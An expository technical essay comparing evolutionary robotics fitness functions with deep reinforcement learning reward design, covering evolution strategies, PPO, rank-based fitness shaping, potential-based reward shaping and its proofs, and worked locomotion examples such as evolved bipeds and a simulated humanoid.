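# Evolutionary Robotics Fitness Design and Deep Reinforcement Learning Reward Engineering: What Carried Over and What Did Not

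## Fitness functions and reward functions

Evolutionary robotics and deep reinforcement learning both produce a robot's controller by trial and error. A person writes a rule that turns the robot's behaviour into numbers, and a search procedure adjusts the controller to raise them. In evolutionary robotics the rule is called a fitness function and gives one score to a whole trial or set of trials, while in reinforcement learning it is called a reward function and gives a number after every time step. Both are hard to write because the search settles on whatever scores well, which may not be what the designer intended, and because even a rule that describes the goal perfectly is useless if no early controller scores anything on it.

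Evolutionary robotics began in the early 1990s, when a few laboratories started to breed robot controllers, and later whole robot bodies, by a loose imitation of natural selection. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, name four founding groups: at the University of Southern California, in Lausanne, at Sussex and at the Italian National Research Council. In California, a human observer watched a six-legged robot try each controller and scored the result. In Lausanne, Floreano and Mondada ran evolution on a real Khepera, a wheeled robot 5 cm across, continuously for up to ten days. Most of the early tasks were simple, such as driving without hitting walls, finding a light or walking. Some of these researchers wanted better robots and others wanted to learn about evolution itself. A 2015 review, *Evolutionary robotics*, still presents both aims.

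Deep reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning with a neural network as the controller. Researchers began using it for difficult simulated walking tasks around 2015, when evolutionary roboticists had already been writing fitness functions for more than twenty years.

### A walking robot, evolved

Researchers in both fields have trained simulated two-legged robots to walk forward. Reil and Husbands (2002), in *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, evolved neural networks that walked a simulated biped in a straight line. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trained another by reinforcement learning, and this section uses their set-up to illustrate both methods. A trial lasts 2,000 steps of 0.01 seconds each, or 20 seconds, unless the robot's centre of mass drops below 0.8 metres,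 which in practice means that it has fallen. The policy (the controller being trained) is a neural network that maps what the robot senses to torques at its joints. It has roughly ten thousand adjustable numbers, called parameters.

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of policies, say fifty, all with random parameters. Each policy controls the robot for one trial, and the fitness function scores the result. Suppose the score is the distance walked in metres. Nearly all of the first fifty fall over immediately and score close to zero, but a few fall forwards or get a foot out first and score slightly higher. The algorithm keeps the best ten and discards the rest. It then refills the population with altered copies of the survivors, using mutation (small random changes to the parameters) and often crossover (mixing the parameters of two parents). The cycle then repeats with the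 new fifty. In the published work on real robots, populations of 20 to 100 were common, and most tasks took between 20 and 300 generations.

An evolution strategy is a close relative that has mattered more to deep reinforcement learning. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that keeps one central policy, with parameters $\theta$, and tries out random perturbations of it. Each perturbation $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers as long as the list of parameters. The algorithm runs one episode (reinforcement learning's word for a trial) with parameters $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation, and records the score $F_i$. After $n$ such episodes it moves the centre:

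$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Perturbations that scored well get a large weight in the sum, so the centre moves towards them. Since each episode yields only one number, the work splits easily across machines. The method solved a simulated humanoid walking task in under ten minutes with 1,440 parallel workers.

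### The same robot, trained by policy gradient

A policy-gradient learner trains a single policy rather than a population. For each joint, the network outputs an average torque, and the motor applies a torque drawn at random from around that average. After running the robot, the learner raises the probability of the draws that turned out better than expected.

"Better than expected" takes some machinery. The reward in the 2015 experiment was

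$$r = v_{\text{fwd}} - 10^{-5}\|u\|^2 - 10^{-5}\|f_{\text{impact}}\|^2 + 0.2$$

which is forward velocity, minus small penalties for large torques and hard impacts, plus a constant for every step before a fall. A robot walking steadily at 1 metre per second earns about 1.2 per step. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return, and learners commonly discount it, multiplying a reward that lies $l$ steps ahead by $\gamma^l$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A second neural network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the discounted return from any state the robot might be in. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and ignoring the end of the episode, a state in the middle of that steady walk has a value of about 120.

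The advantage of an action is the amount by which it beats the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The simplest estimate of it uses a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For an ordinary step of the steady walk this comes to $1.2 + 0.99 \times 120 - 120 = 0$, as it should. Now suppose that a random draw makes the robot lurch. It moves faster for a moment and earns 1.5, but ends up off balance, in a state worth only 60. The estimate is $1.5 + 0.99 \times 60 - 120 = -59.1$. The reward went up and the advantage is heavily negative, because the value function registers the coming fall before it happens. (Schulman and his co-authors in fact blend such estimates over many steps, since a single step leans too hard on a value function that may be wrong.) The update then follows the average of

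$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$$

over all the steps collected. The gradient points in the direction that makes action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$, and the estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ sets how far to go that way, or how far to back off. One round used 50,000 steps, enough for 25 full episodes, and a thousand rounds, equal to 5.8 days of simulated time, gave a fast and stable gait.

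*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, PPO, that reuses each batch of data for several updates but removes the incentive to make any action much more or less probable than it was when the data was collected. This limit, called clipping, is usually set at a change of 20 per cent. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82. Without any restraint, the same updates averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that PPO became one of the most popular algorithms of its type, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it in much the same form, including the learned value function.

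### What each learner gets, and what it varies

A robot might cover ten metres in each of two trials, walking well and then tripping over its own foot in one, and staggering for half the time before recovering in the other. If fitness is distance, both trials score 10, and the evolutionary update has no information to separate the good stretches from the bad ones. A policy-gradient method uses a reward for each step and, if its value function is accurate enough, can reinforce the walking and discourage the trip within the same episode.

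That is a real advantage, but it comes with noise. Salimans and colleagues point out that the noise in a plain policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, because every action in the episode was a separate random draw and any of them might have caused the result. Discounting and value functions reduce the noise, but they risk introducing bias when actions have lasting effects. An evolution strategy needs neither. Its update also doesn't depend on when rewards arrive in the episode, so giving the whole sum at the last step would produce the same update.

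The two learners also differ in whether they vary the policy or its actions. A mutation to the policy lasts the whole trial, so if it makes the robot limp, the robot limps for 20 seconds and is scored on that gait. Random variation in the actions changes a hundred times a second. This difference may partly explain why the evolution strategy found humanoid gaits, including sideways and backwards walking, that Salimans and his co-authors never saw from the policy-gradient method they compared it with.

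Whether varying parameters or varying actions takes fewer samples depends on the problem. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) derives upper bounds on the number of samples each needs to get close to a point where the policy stops improving. The bound for varying parameters grows with $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The bound for varying actions grows with $p^2H^4$, where $p$ is the number of action dimensions and $H$ is the length of the episode. Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the second bound by sixteen but does not change the first. These are worst-case bounds and shouldn't be used to estimate how many samples a real robot would need, but the paper's experiments were broadly consistent with them. Action noise did better on one-step problems with many parameters, and parameter noise did relatively better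 as episodes got longer. Salimans and his co-authors reasonably object to measuring difficulty by the number of parameters, since feeding a network every input twice adds parameters without making the problem harder.

The standard form of PPO explores by varying its actions, whereas evolution varies parameters, but some reinforcement learning methods also vary parameters. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) added parameter noise to deep reinforcement learning and acknowledged that the approach is close to evolution strategies. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists earlier cases, including a 2012 comparison on a simulated reaching task in which noise held fixed for a whole episode beat noise redrawn at every step.

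### Ranks, magnitudes and three meanings of "shaping"

The policy-gradient update weights each action by its advantage, so before clipping, an action with an advantage of 40 gets ten times the weight of one with an advantage of 4. Many evolutionary algorithms ignore the size of fitness differences. For example, an algorithm that keeps the best ten of fifty candidates only has to identify those ten.

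The evolution strategy's formula does multiply by the raw score, and this can go wrong. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) describes how a few extreme scores distort the update, so that the search converges too early or becomes numerically unstable. The usual remedy is rank-based fitness shaping, which replaces each score by a value that depends only on its place in the population. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives a simple version, $\text{rank}/N - 0.5$, with the worst of $N$ scores ranked 1, and mentions standardization (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation) as the alternative that keeps magnitudes. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, use a steeper formula that gives most of the positive weight to the very best and treats the bottom half alike. Suppose that four policies walk 1, 2, 3 and 30 metres:

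| Distance walked | Standardized | Simple rank formula | Wierstra and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.73 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3 m | −0.49 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 m | −0.58 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 1 m | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Standardization leaves the three short walks almost indistinguishable, since the long one dominates both the mean and the spread. The simple rank formula spaces them evenly. If the best robot had walked 4 metres instead of 30, neither rank column would change. This limits the damage if the 30 metres was a fluke, but if it came from the first policy that can actually walk, ranking discards the information about how much better that policy is. Salimans and colleagues judged ranking worthwhile because it reduced the influence of outliers and made the search less likely to get stuck early on.

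A designer who selects by rank can therefore report distance in centimetres, square it, or add a hundred to every score without changing the course of evolution, but the order still has to be right. If fitness combines distance with energy use, changing their relative weights can reorder the population, and ranking does not correct badly chosen weights.

The name is unfortunate because "shaping" already had two other meanings. The oldest comes from animal training, where it means rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the word to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". To teach a pigeon to peck a spot, the trainer first gives it food for turning towards the spot, then, as it improves, only for approaching the spot, and finally only for touching it with its beak. Some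 roboticists in the 1990s adopted both the word and the practice, calling it "robot shaping".

In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding terms to the task reward to make learning easier. If the walking robot's task is to cross a finishing line, the designer might add a small reward for each centimetre of progress. The added terms can stay the same throughout training. Some authors use the term only for one family of added terms, built from a function of the robot's state. Rank-based fitness shaping is unrelated to both practices. It changes only how much each finished trial influences the search, and adds no hint about how to walk.

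### How much the designer puts into the score

Evolutionary roboticists worried about how much of the solution they were building into the fitness function. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2009), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, surveyed the field and sorted fitness functions into seven classes by how much prior knowledge they contain. The functions with the most prior knowledge score a robot on how well it matches a set of recorded correct responses. "Behavioural" functions come next and reward particular ways of acting, such as turning when a front sensor fires. "Aggregate" functions contain the least and measure only whether the robot completed the task. In between are functions or environments that get harder in stages, competition between robots, and "tailored" functions, which combine behavioural and aggregate measures.

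It is tempting to boil all this down to a contrast in which evolution works from sparse feedback and reinforcement learning from dense. Silva and colleagues come close to it when they write that evolution needs only sparse feedback, in the form of a fitness score. That is true of what reaches the algorithm, but much less true of what goes into the score. Nelson and colleagues found that researchers computed fitness as a sum or average over time steps in almost all the work they covered,

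$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} f(t)$$

with $f$ often built from things like wheel speed and sensor readings at that instant. Put a reinforcement learner in place of the evolutionary algorithm and $f$ could serve as its reward function more or less as it stands. Even "distance walked", which looks like a single measurement at the finish, is the sum of forward velocity over all the steps, times the length of a step.

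A score added up over time steps can still give little guidance. In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai had a Khepera robot drive to one end of an arena to switch on a light, then cross to the other end and stay in a grey zone beneath it. Fitness was the number of time steps spent in the zone with the light on, divided by the 500 available. Although this counts individual steps, a robot that switched on the light but never reached the zone scored zero, the same as one that never moved. How often to score a learner and how much guidance each score gives are separate choices, and designers in both fields have made them in every combination.

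Because of this overlap, the history is worth checking technique by technique. Deep reinforcement learning researchers may have taken a lesson from evolutionary robotics and credited it, in which case there should be a citation or an acknowledgement. They may have rediscovered it independently, which is harder to establish because ideas also spread through conversation and shared code, so a missing citation proves little by itself. Or the lesson may not apply because it depends on something that the other kind of learner lacks. In one clear case of credit, Salimans and his co-authors took rank-based fitness shaping from Wierstra's group and cited them in a paper for a reinforcement-learning audience, but they used it inside an evolution strategy. PPO as published has no population of scores to rank, because it compares actions with a value estimate rather than whole trials with one another.

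## Potential-based shaping, and why it does little for an evolutionary algorithm

Shaping rewards can lead an agent to learn something other than the intended task. In the standard example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a reinforcement learner to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. A beginner almost never reaches the goal by luck, so they also rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

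*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a row of four states and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move along the row earns −1, and the move into the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move to the right then earns 2 and a move to the left still earns −1, so stepping right and back again earns 1. With no discounting and no time limit, the learner does better by moving back and forth forever than by collecting the 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move to the left, the round trip earns −2, as it did originally, and the incentive to move back and forth disappears.

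### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state looks. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

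$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any $\Phi$, even a badly mistaken one, though a mistaken $\Phi$ may slow learning.

To prove that the form is sufficient, add up the discounted extra rewards over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

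Every state between the first and the last contributes twice to the sum, with a plus sign when the robot arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel and only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the task never stops, $\gamma$ is below 1, and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the robot started, not on what it did. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies does not change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore also remain near-optimal.

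With potential-based shaping, the robot cannot raise its total discounted return by looping, but individual moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards. People sometimes say that a loop earns no shaping reward, which isn't quite right, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August.

Ng and colleagues also proved that a difference of potentials is the only kind of added term that is safe whatever the task's dynamics and original reward. Any other term makes an inferior policy come out best in some task. But a designer normally has one particular task, in which other terms may be harmless. If a robot has only two routes to choose from and one returns 10 more than the other, an extra reward that totals between 0 and 1 on either route can't reverse the choice, whatever its form.

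*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) later proved that potentials remain the only safe additive terms even if the guarantee only has to hold for a much smaller set of dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) instead considers a single given task and characterises all the changes to its reward function that preserve the optimal policies.

### Shaping as a head start

The theorem explains why the extra reward is safe but not why it helps. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave a precise answer for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for each action in each state. The entry estimates the discounted return from taking that action and behaving as well as possible afterwards. After each move the learner shifts the entry by a fraction of its error,

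$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Suppose one learner receives the shaping reward and starts with a table of zeros, while another receives no shaping but starts with $\Phi(s)$ in every entry for state $s$. On the first move, the shaped learner's error is $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, because its table entries are zero. The other learner has the same error, because $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and $\Phi(s)$ come from its table. Equal errors lead to equal corrections, so the two tables keep differing by exactly $\Phi(s)$ as long as both learners have the same experiences. That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. Potential-based shaping thus gives the learner better first guesses, and in a small discrete world the designer could write $\Phi$ into the table instead. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to neural networks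 without further argument.

Ng and colleagues recommended using an estimate of the optimal value function as the potential, which is the return that the best policy would get from each state. In one of their test worlds, a robot crosses a square grid from corner to corner and receives a reward of -1 for each step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. With a perfect estimate, and moves that always succeed, the best action in every state has a shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner only has to look one step ahead.

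Shaping has a similar effect on the policy-gradient learner described earlier, which evaluates an action by the one-step advantage $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. It helps early in training, while the value function $V$ is still near zero, because the shaping reward directly changes that estimate and pushes the policy towards states with high potential. As $V$ learns to predict the shaped returns, it comes to include $-\Phi$, and the shaping terms cancel. The exact advantages are the same with or without shaping.

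### Where episodes end

Because robot trials end, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish. It can differ between policies and so change which one is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by requiring a potential of zero in every state where an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes the state the robot is in when a time limit ends the trial. The shaping reward for the last step then subtracts the potential built up over the earlier steps.

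Suppose a robot starts in state 0 of a row of four states and has to reach state 3, where the episode ends. The potentials of states 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2, 3 and 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. One policy goes straight to state 3, and another returns to state 0 once on the way.

| Path | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1-2-3 | +0.8, +0.7, −3 | −1 | −1.5 |
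| 0-1-0-1-2-3 | +0.8, −1.1, +0.8, +0.7, −3 | −1 | −1.8 |

Shaping lowers both discounted returns by 1, the potential of the starting state. If the task itself gives a reward of 1 on arrival, the direct path has a return of 0.81 without shaping and the detour 0.66. With shaping, the returns are −0.19 and −0.34, so the direct path is still better by the same margin.

Now suppose a time limit stops the trial after four steps and the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero. A robot that goes 0-1-2-1-2 ends in state 2 and keeps that state's potential of 3. Its shaped return is $0.9^4 \times 3 - 1$, or about 0.97, which is higher than the −0.19 for the robot that went straight to the goal, so the best policy is to hover one step short of the goal until time runs out.

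### The same reward, added up before anyone looks at it

A learner that gets its reward step by step receives +0.8 the first time the robot in the example moves from state 0 to state 1. It can learn from that reward immediately, before it has ever reached state 3. An evolutionary algorithm gets a single score at the end of the trial. If that score is the discounted return, shaping subtracts 1 from the score of every policy in the population.

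Shaping does not help early in training, when guidance matters most. Suppose no robot in the first generation reaches the goal. Some shuttle between states 0 and 1, and a few get as far as state 2. They all score 0 without shaping and −1 with it, provided the potential is properly set to zero at the time limit. This is the bootstrap problem, in which every early controller scores the same and the search has no differences to select on, and shaping does not solve it. Selection by rank gives the same survivors as it would without shaping. An evolution strategy that uses raw scores multiplies each random perturbation by its score, so the shared −1 multiplies the sum of all the perturbations, which is zero on average, and can add only noise.

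So an evolutionary algorithm that selects on discounted return gains nothing from potential-based shaping. This is an inference from the telescoping sum, and none of the papers discussed here draws it for evolution. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) come closest, in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, with a remark about reinforcement learning. They observe that under Grześ's rule, in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, all trajectories that miss it have the same return. The learner therefore can't tell from the return how close it came.

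They deliberately broke the rule. They take the potential from the solution of a simplified version of the task and leave it in place at the end of the episode, which creates a lasting bias towards promising states but may change the best policy. One learner explores with this biased reward. A second learns from the same recorded experience with the original reward, and they keep the second learner's policy. This works because some reinforcement learning algorithms can improve one policy using experience collected by another. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms have no direct equivalent because they must run a policy to score it.

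Shaping needs a learner that uses rewards before their sum is complete, and not every reinforcement learning method does. A policy-gradient method with no value function, which weighted every action in an episode by the return of the whole episode, would be as insensitive to shaping as an evolutionary algorithm. The shared −1 would be a constant offset, with no effect on the average update. One explanation of shaping's benefits, which Bahrpeyma traces to Laud and DeJong's work in 2003, is that it shortens the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. For a learner that receives one number per trial, that horizon is the whole trial however the designer distributes the reward within it.

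### When shaping does reach the score

The argument assumes that the score is a discounted return, that the potential is zero at the end of the episode, and that all individuals start from the same state. Real fitness functions often break one of these conditions, and shaping then does affect selection, though seldom usefully.

Fitness is usually an undiscounted sum or average over the time steps. If a designer copies a shaping reward with $\gamma = 0.9$ into such a sum, the two paths in the example no longer shift equally. They lose 1.5 and 1.8. Rearranging the undiscounted sum shows where the difference comes from:

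$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi(s_t)$$

The last term penalises the robot for time in states with high potential. Here it happens to favour the direct path. But ten extra steps in state 2, next to the goal, would add a penalty of 3, while ten extra steps in state 0 would add only 1, which is the reverse of the hint the designer meant to give. If the designer instead expresses the same preferences as minus the distance to the goal, with potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0, the robot receives a bonus for lingering, and the bonus is largest at the start. Leaving $\gamma$ out of the shaping reward removes this distortion, but the shaping then has no effect on the ranking.

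Shaping is more useful to evolution if the potential is not set to zero at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the shaping rewards then sum to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, so a robot that stops in state 2 gets 2 and one that stops in state 0 gets nothing, and evolution can select on the difference. Forward velocity is a reward of this kind, with the robot's position as the potential. But this only adds a measure of the final state to the fitness function, which the designer could have computed once at the end. Shaping is also no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, because a robot may do better on the added measure than on the task.

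Starting states matter when they differ between policies. A trial that begins in state 0 loses 1, and a trial that begins in state 2 loses 3. If every policy has the same set of starts, the average loss is the same for all of them. If each policy gets its own random starts, a poor potential adds noise to the comparison. A good potential reduces the noise, because subtracting a realistic estimate of what the start was worth removes the advantage of a robot that began next to the goal. This makes the scores more accurate but does not guide the search toward the goal.

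The designer of a fitness function can make Randløv and Alstrøm's mistake of rewarding progress towards a goal without penalising retreats. Strictly potential-based shaping would fix this, but for a learner that receives only the return, it would also remove the guidance that the progress reward was meant to provide.

### A humanoid with three versions of its reward

Most experiments on potential-based shaping used grids or other small tasks. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid learning to run. They held the arms still and used PPO to train a policy for the ten leg joints, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel. The basic reward had positive terms for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalties for jerky movements, large torques, joints near their limits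 and episodes that ended in failure.

They added three hints to this basic reward, all common in work on walking robots: keep the body upright, keep it 0.6 metres high, and keep the legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. In one condition, the hints were direct terms, added to the reward at every step according to the robot's current posture. In another, they used the same three functions as potentials, so the robot gained reward only when its posture improved and lost reward when it got worse. The third condition had no hints. They tuned the weights for each version, trained it ten times and compared the results on the basic reward alone.

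| Reward | Variance of final return over ten runs | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reward only | 2.025 | Legs turned inwards; many failures in fast turns |
| With direct terms | 1.905 | Average body height 0.596 m |
| With potential-based terms | 0.946 | Average body height 0.639 m |

Potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, whereas earlier papers had reported large gains on small problems. The halved variance is suggestive, but ten runs are few for comparing variances. With two groups of ten, a standard F-test would require a variance ratio of about 3.2, and here the ratio is 2.

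Jeon and colleagues got a more convincing result when they trained with one hint at a time and varied its weight from 0.1 to 10 times the tuned value. With potential-based terms, the results stayed much the same. With direct terms, heavy weights made the robot satisfy the hint at the expense of running. The upright-posture hint did the most damage, since a running body naturally leans and sways. This fits the theory well, because a potential-based term cannot change the order of the policies even at ten times the weight. The body heights also fit the theory. The direct term held the robot almost exactly at 0.6 metres, while the potential-based version let it settle about 4 centimetres higher, where its basic reward was slightly better.

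Strictly speaking, though, the theorem did not cover this experiment. PPO discounted its returns with $\gamma = 0.99$, but training was unstable when the shaping terms used the same value, so the team set $\gamma = 1$ in those terms and accepted the loss of exact invariance. A line of algebra, not theirs, shows how much they gave up:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

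The bracketed term is exact potential-based shaping. The remainder directly rewards good posture at a hundredth of the potential's weight. For body height, this is one two-hundredth of the direct condition's term, because that condition used twice the weight of the potential-based one. The experiment therefore nearly satisfied the theorem's conditions.

A result in Müller and Kudenko's paper suggests why $\gamma = 0.99$ caused trouble. With positive potentials, an improvement smaller than

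$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

earns a negative shaping reward. For a potential of 0.9 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.009 per step. The humanoid's controller acted 100 times a second, and posture may well improve by less than that in a hundredth of a second. The robot would then lose reward for getting better, and it would lose reward at every step in which it simply held a perfect posture. These losses cancel in the full discounted sum, but a learner that is still estimating its value function has to cope with them as they come.

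### Offsets, bonuses and changing potentials

Müller and Kudenko mainly studied the constant that a designer can add to every potential, which is irrelevant under the theorem. They gave a Q-learner the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied the starting values in the learner's table. It learned quickly when the values started at or very near zero, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

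The reason is that with an ideal potential, the best action earns a shaped reward of zero. If untried actions start with an estimate of 1, they all look better than the best action, so the learner tries every one of them even after finding it. If they start at −1, the first mediocre action can look better than everything untried, and the learner keeps repeating it. Starting values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state adds $b$ to the reward of every step that doesn't end the episode, and $b$ can be chosen to offset the starting estimates. They also demonstrated the method with deep reinforcement learning on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

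Because terminal potentials must stay at zero, the shift adds a large correction to the last move of an episode, which can draw the learner towards ending the episode or push it away from the goal. This problem does not arise for an algorithm that selects on discounted return from a fixed start, because the shift only changes the constant added to every candidate's return.

Other recent work drops the potential form but still tries to leave the best policies unchanged. Most of it concerns exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. Bonuses help when task rewards are rare, but an agent can end up pursuing the bonus instead of the task, as the bicycle agent did with its reward for progress. An earlier family of methods made bonuses safe by adding them during the episode and subtracting the accumulated amount at the end. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in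 *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several safe methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where points are rare, and found that none did better than the unmodified bonus.

Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, corrects the bonus only where it would change which action is preferable, and only by enough to prevent that. It can therefore give one policy a larger total bonus than another from the same starting state, which no strict potential can do, and it did improve on the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues also prove that some additions to the reward that no potential of the usual kind can produce still preserve the best policies. A learner that receives only the return could in principle detect a difference in total bonus. But ADOPS computes its corrections from estimated values of states and actions, which an ordinary evolutionary algorithm doesn't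 have. It also guarantees only that the best policies stay best, so the ranking of the poor ones, which selection relies on in the first generations, may change in any way.

Potentials may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that invariance still holds if the shaping reward uses the old state's potential at the time the robot leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the robot arrives. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training, using a model that interprets images. Bahrpeyma warns that learners that store and reuse old moves can lose this guarantee. If the program updates a stored move's arrival potential but keeps the old departure potential, the sum no longer telescopes. He also notes that the theorems establish that shaping is safe,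 but the theory of when it speeds up learning is much less developed and mostly covers special cases.

### Evolving the potential

Evolution can still help by searching for the potential while another algorithm does the learning. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) represented the potential as a neural network and adjusted its parameters with the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues. To score each candidate, they trained a new policy with PPO using that potential and measured the area under its learning curve, which is larger the sooner the policy performs well. They ran 300 generations of 64 candidates each. On three simulated walking and hopping robots, PPO learned faster with the evolved potentials than with the ordinary hand-written reward. The evolved potentials also matched or beat a strong alternative, using a trained expert's value function as the potential. Sapora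 and colleagues suspect that such a value function is accurate only in the states an expert visits, whereas a beginner needs guidance in the states beginners reach.

Here it is an advantage that return-based scoring ignores shaping. EvIL's shaping terms are undiscounted, and the last step of each episode returns the potential to its starting value, so they add exactly zero to the total. A candidate therefore can't raise its fitness by giving more reward. It scores well only if the policy trained with it improves faster. Finding one potential takes 19,200 partial training runs, and the paper acknowledges that on a physical robot these would probably outweigh the savings. It recommends the method where the search can run in a simulator that needs little compute.

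## How locomotion rewards are built, from distance walked to many weighted terms

The obvious way to score a walking robot is to measure how far it gets. In 1994, a computer-graphics researcher evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together, building the bodies from rectangular blocks, and scored the walkers on their speed over the ground in trials of perhaps ten seconds. A creature can pick up speed just by falling over, so the simulator first let each body collapse, without friction or muscle forces, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. For swimmers, the score used the greatest distance from the starting point, which favoured straight swimming over circling. It also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, which favoured steady movement over a single push. The score did not specify a gait, and the successful walkers shuffled, hobbled, crawled like inchworms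 or rocked themselves along by wagging a limb in the air.

### An evolved biped

Reil and Husbands scored their biped in much the same way. It consisted of two legs joined at the hips, with six controlled angles and no feet, arms or sensors. A network of ten neurons moved the joints. Fitness was the straight-line distance between the start and the place where the trial ended:

$$F = \sqrt{x_T^2 + y_T^2}$$

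$x_T$ and $y_T$ are the robot's horizontal coordinates, measured from the start, at the end time $T$. The trial ended after 50 seconds, or as soon as the robot's centre of gravity dropped below a set height. A robot that fell kept the distance it had covered but could not add to it, and there was no further penalty. The height rule also excluded grotesque ways of moving and saved computing time on hopeless candidates.

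The formula measured distance from the starting point instead of the length of the path, so walking in circles earned nothing. Every evolved controller made its robot walk in a straight line, but the formula didn't specify a direction, and some of the robots walked backwards.

Reil and Husbands ran evolution 100 times, for 120 generations each. In 10 per cent of the runs, the best robot was still walking after 50 seconds, having covered 20.6 metres on average. In the others, it fell after an average of 7.9 metres. Most of these failures got their distance from the network's initial activity, before it settled and stopped producing a rhythm. Adding a fitness term for cyclic activity raised the success rate to 80 per cent. The number of successful controllers per hour of computing did not rise as much, because the height rule had already kept failed trials short.

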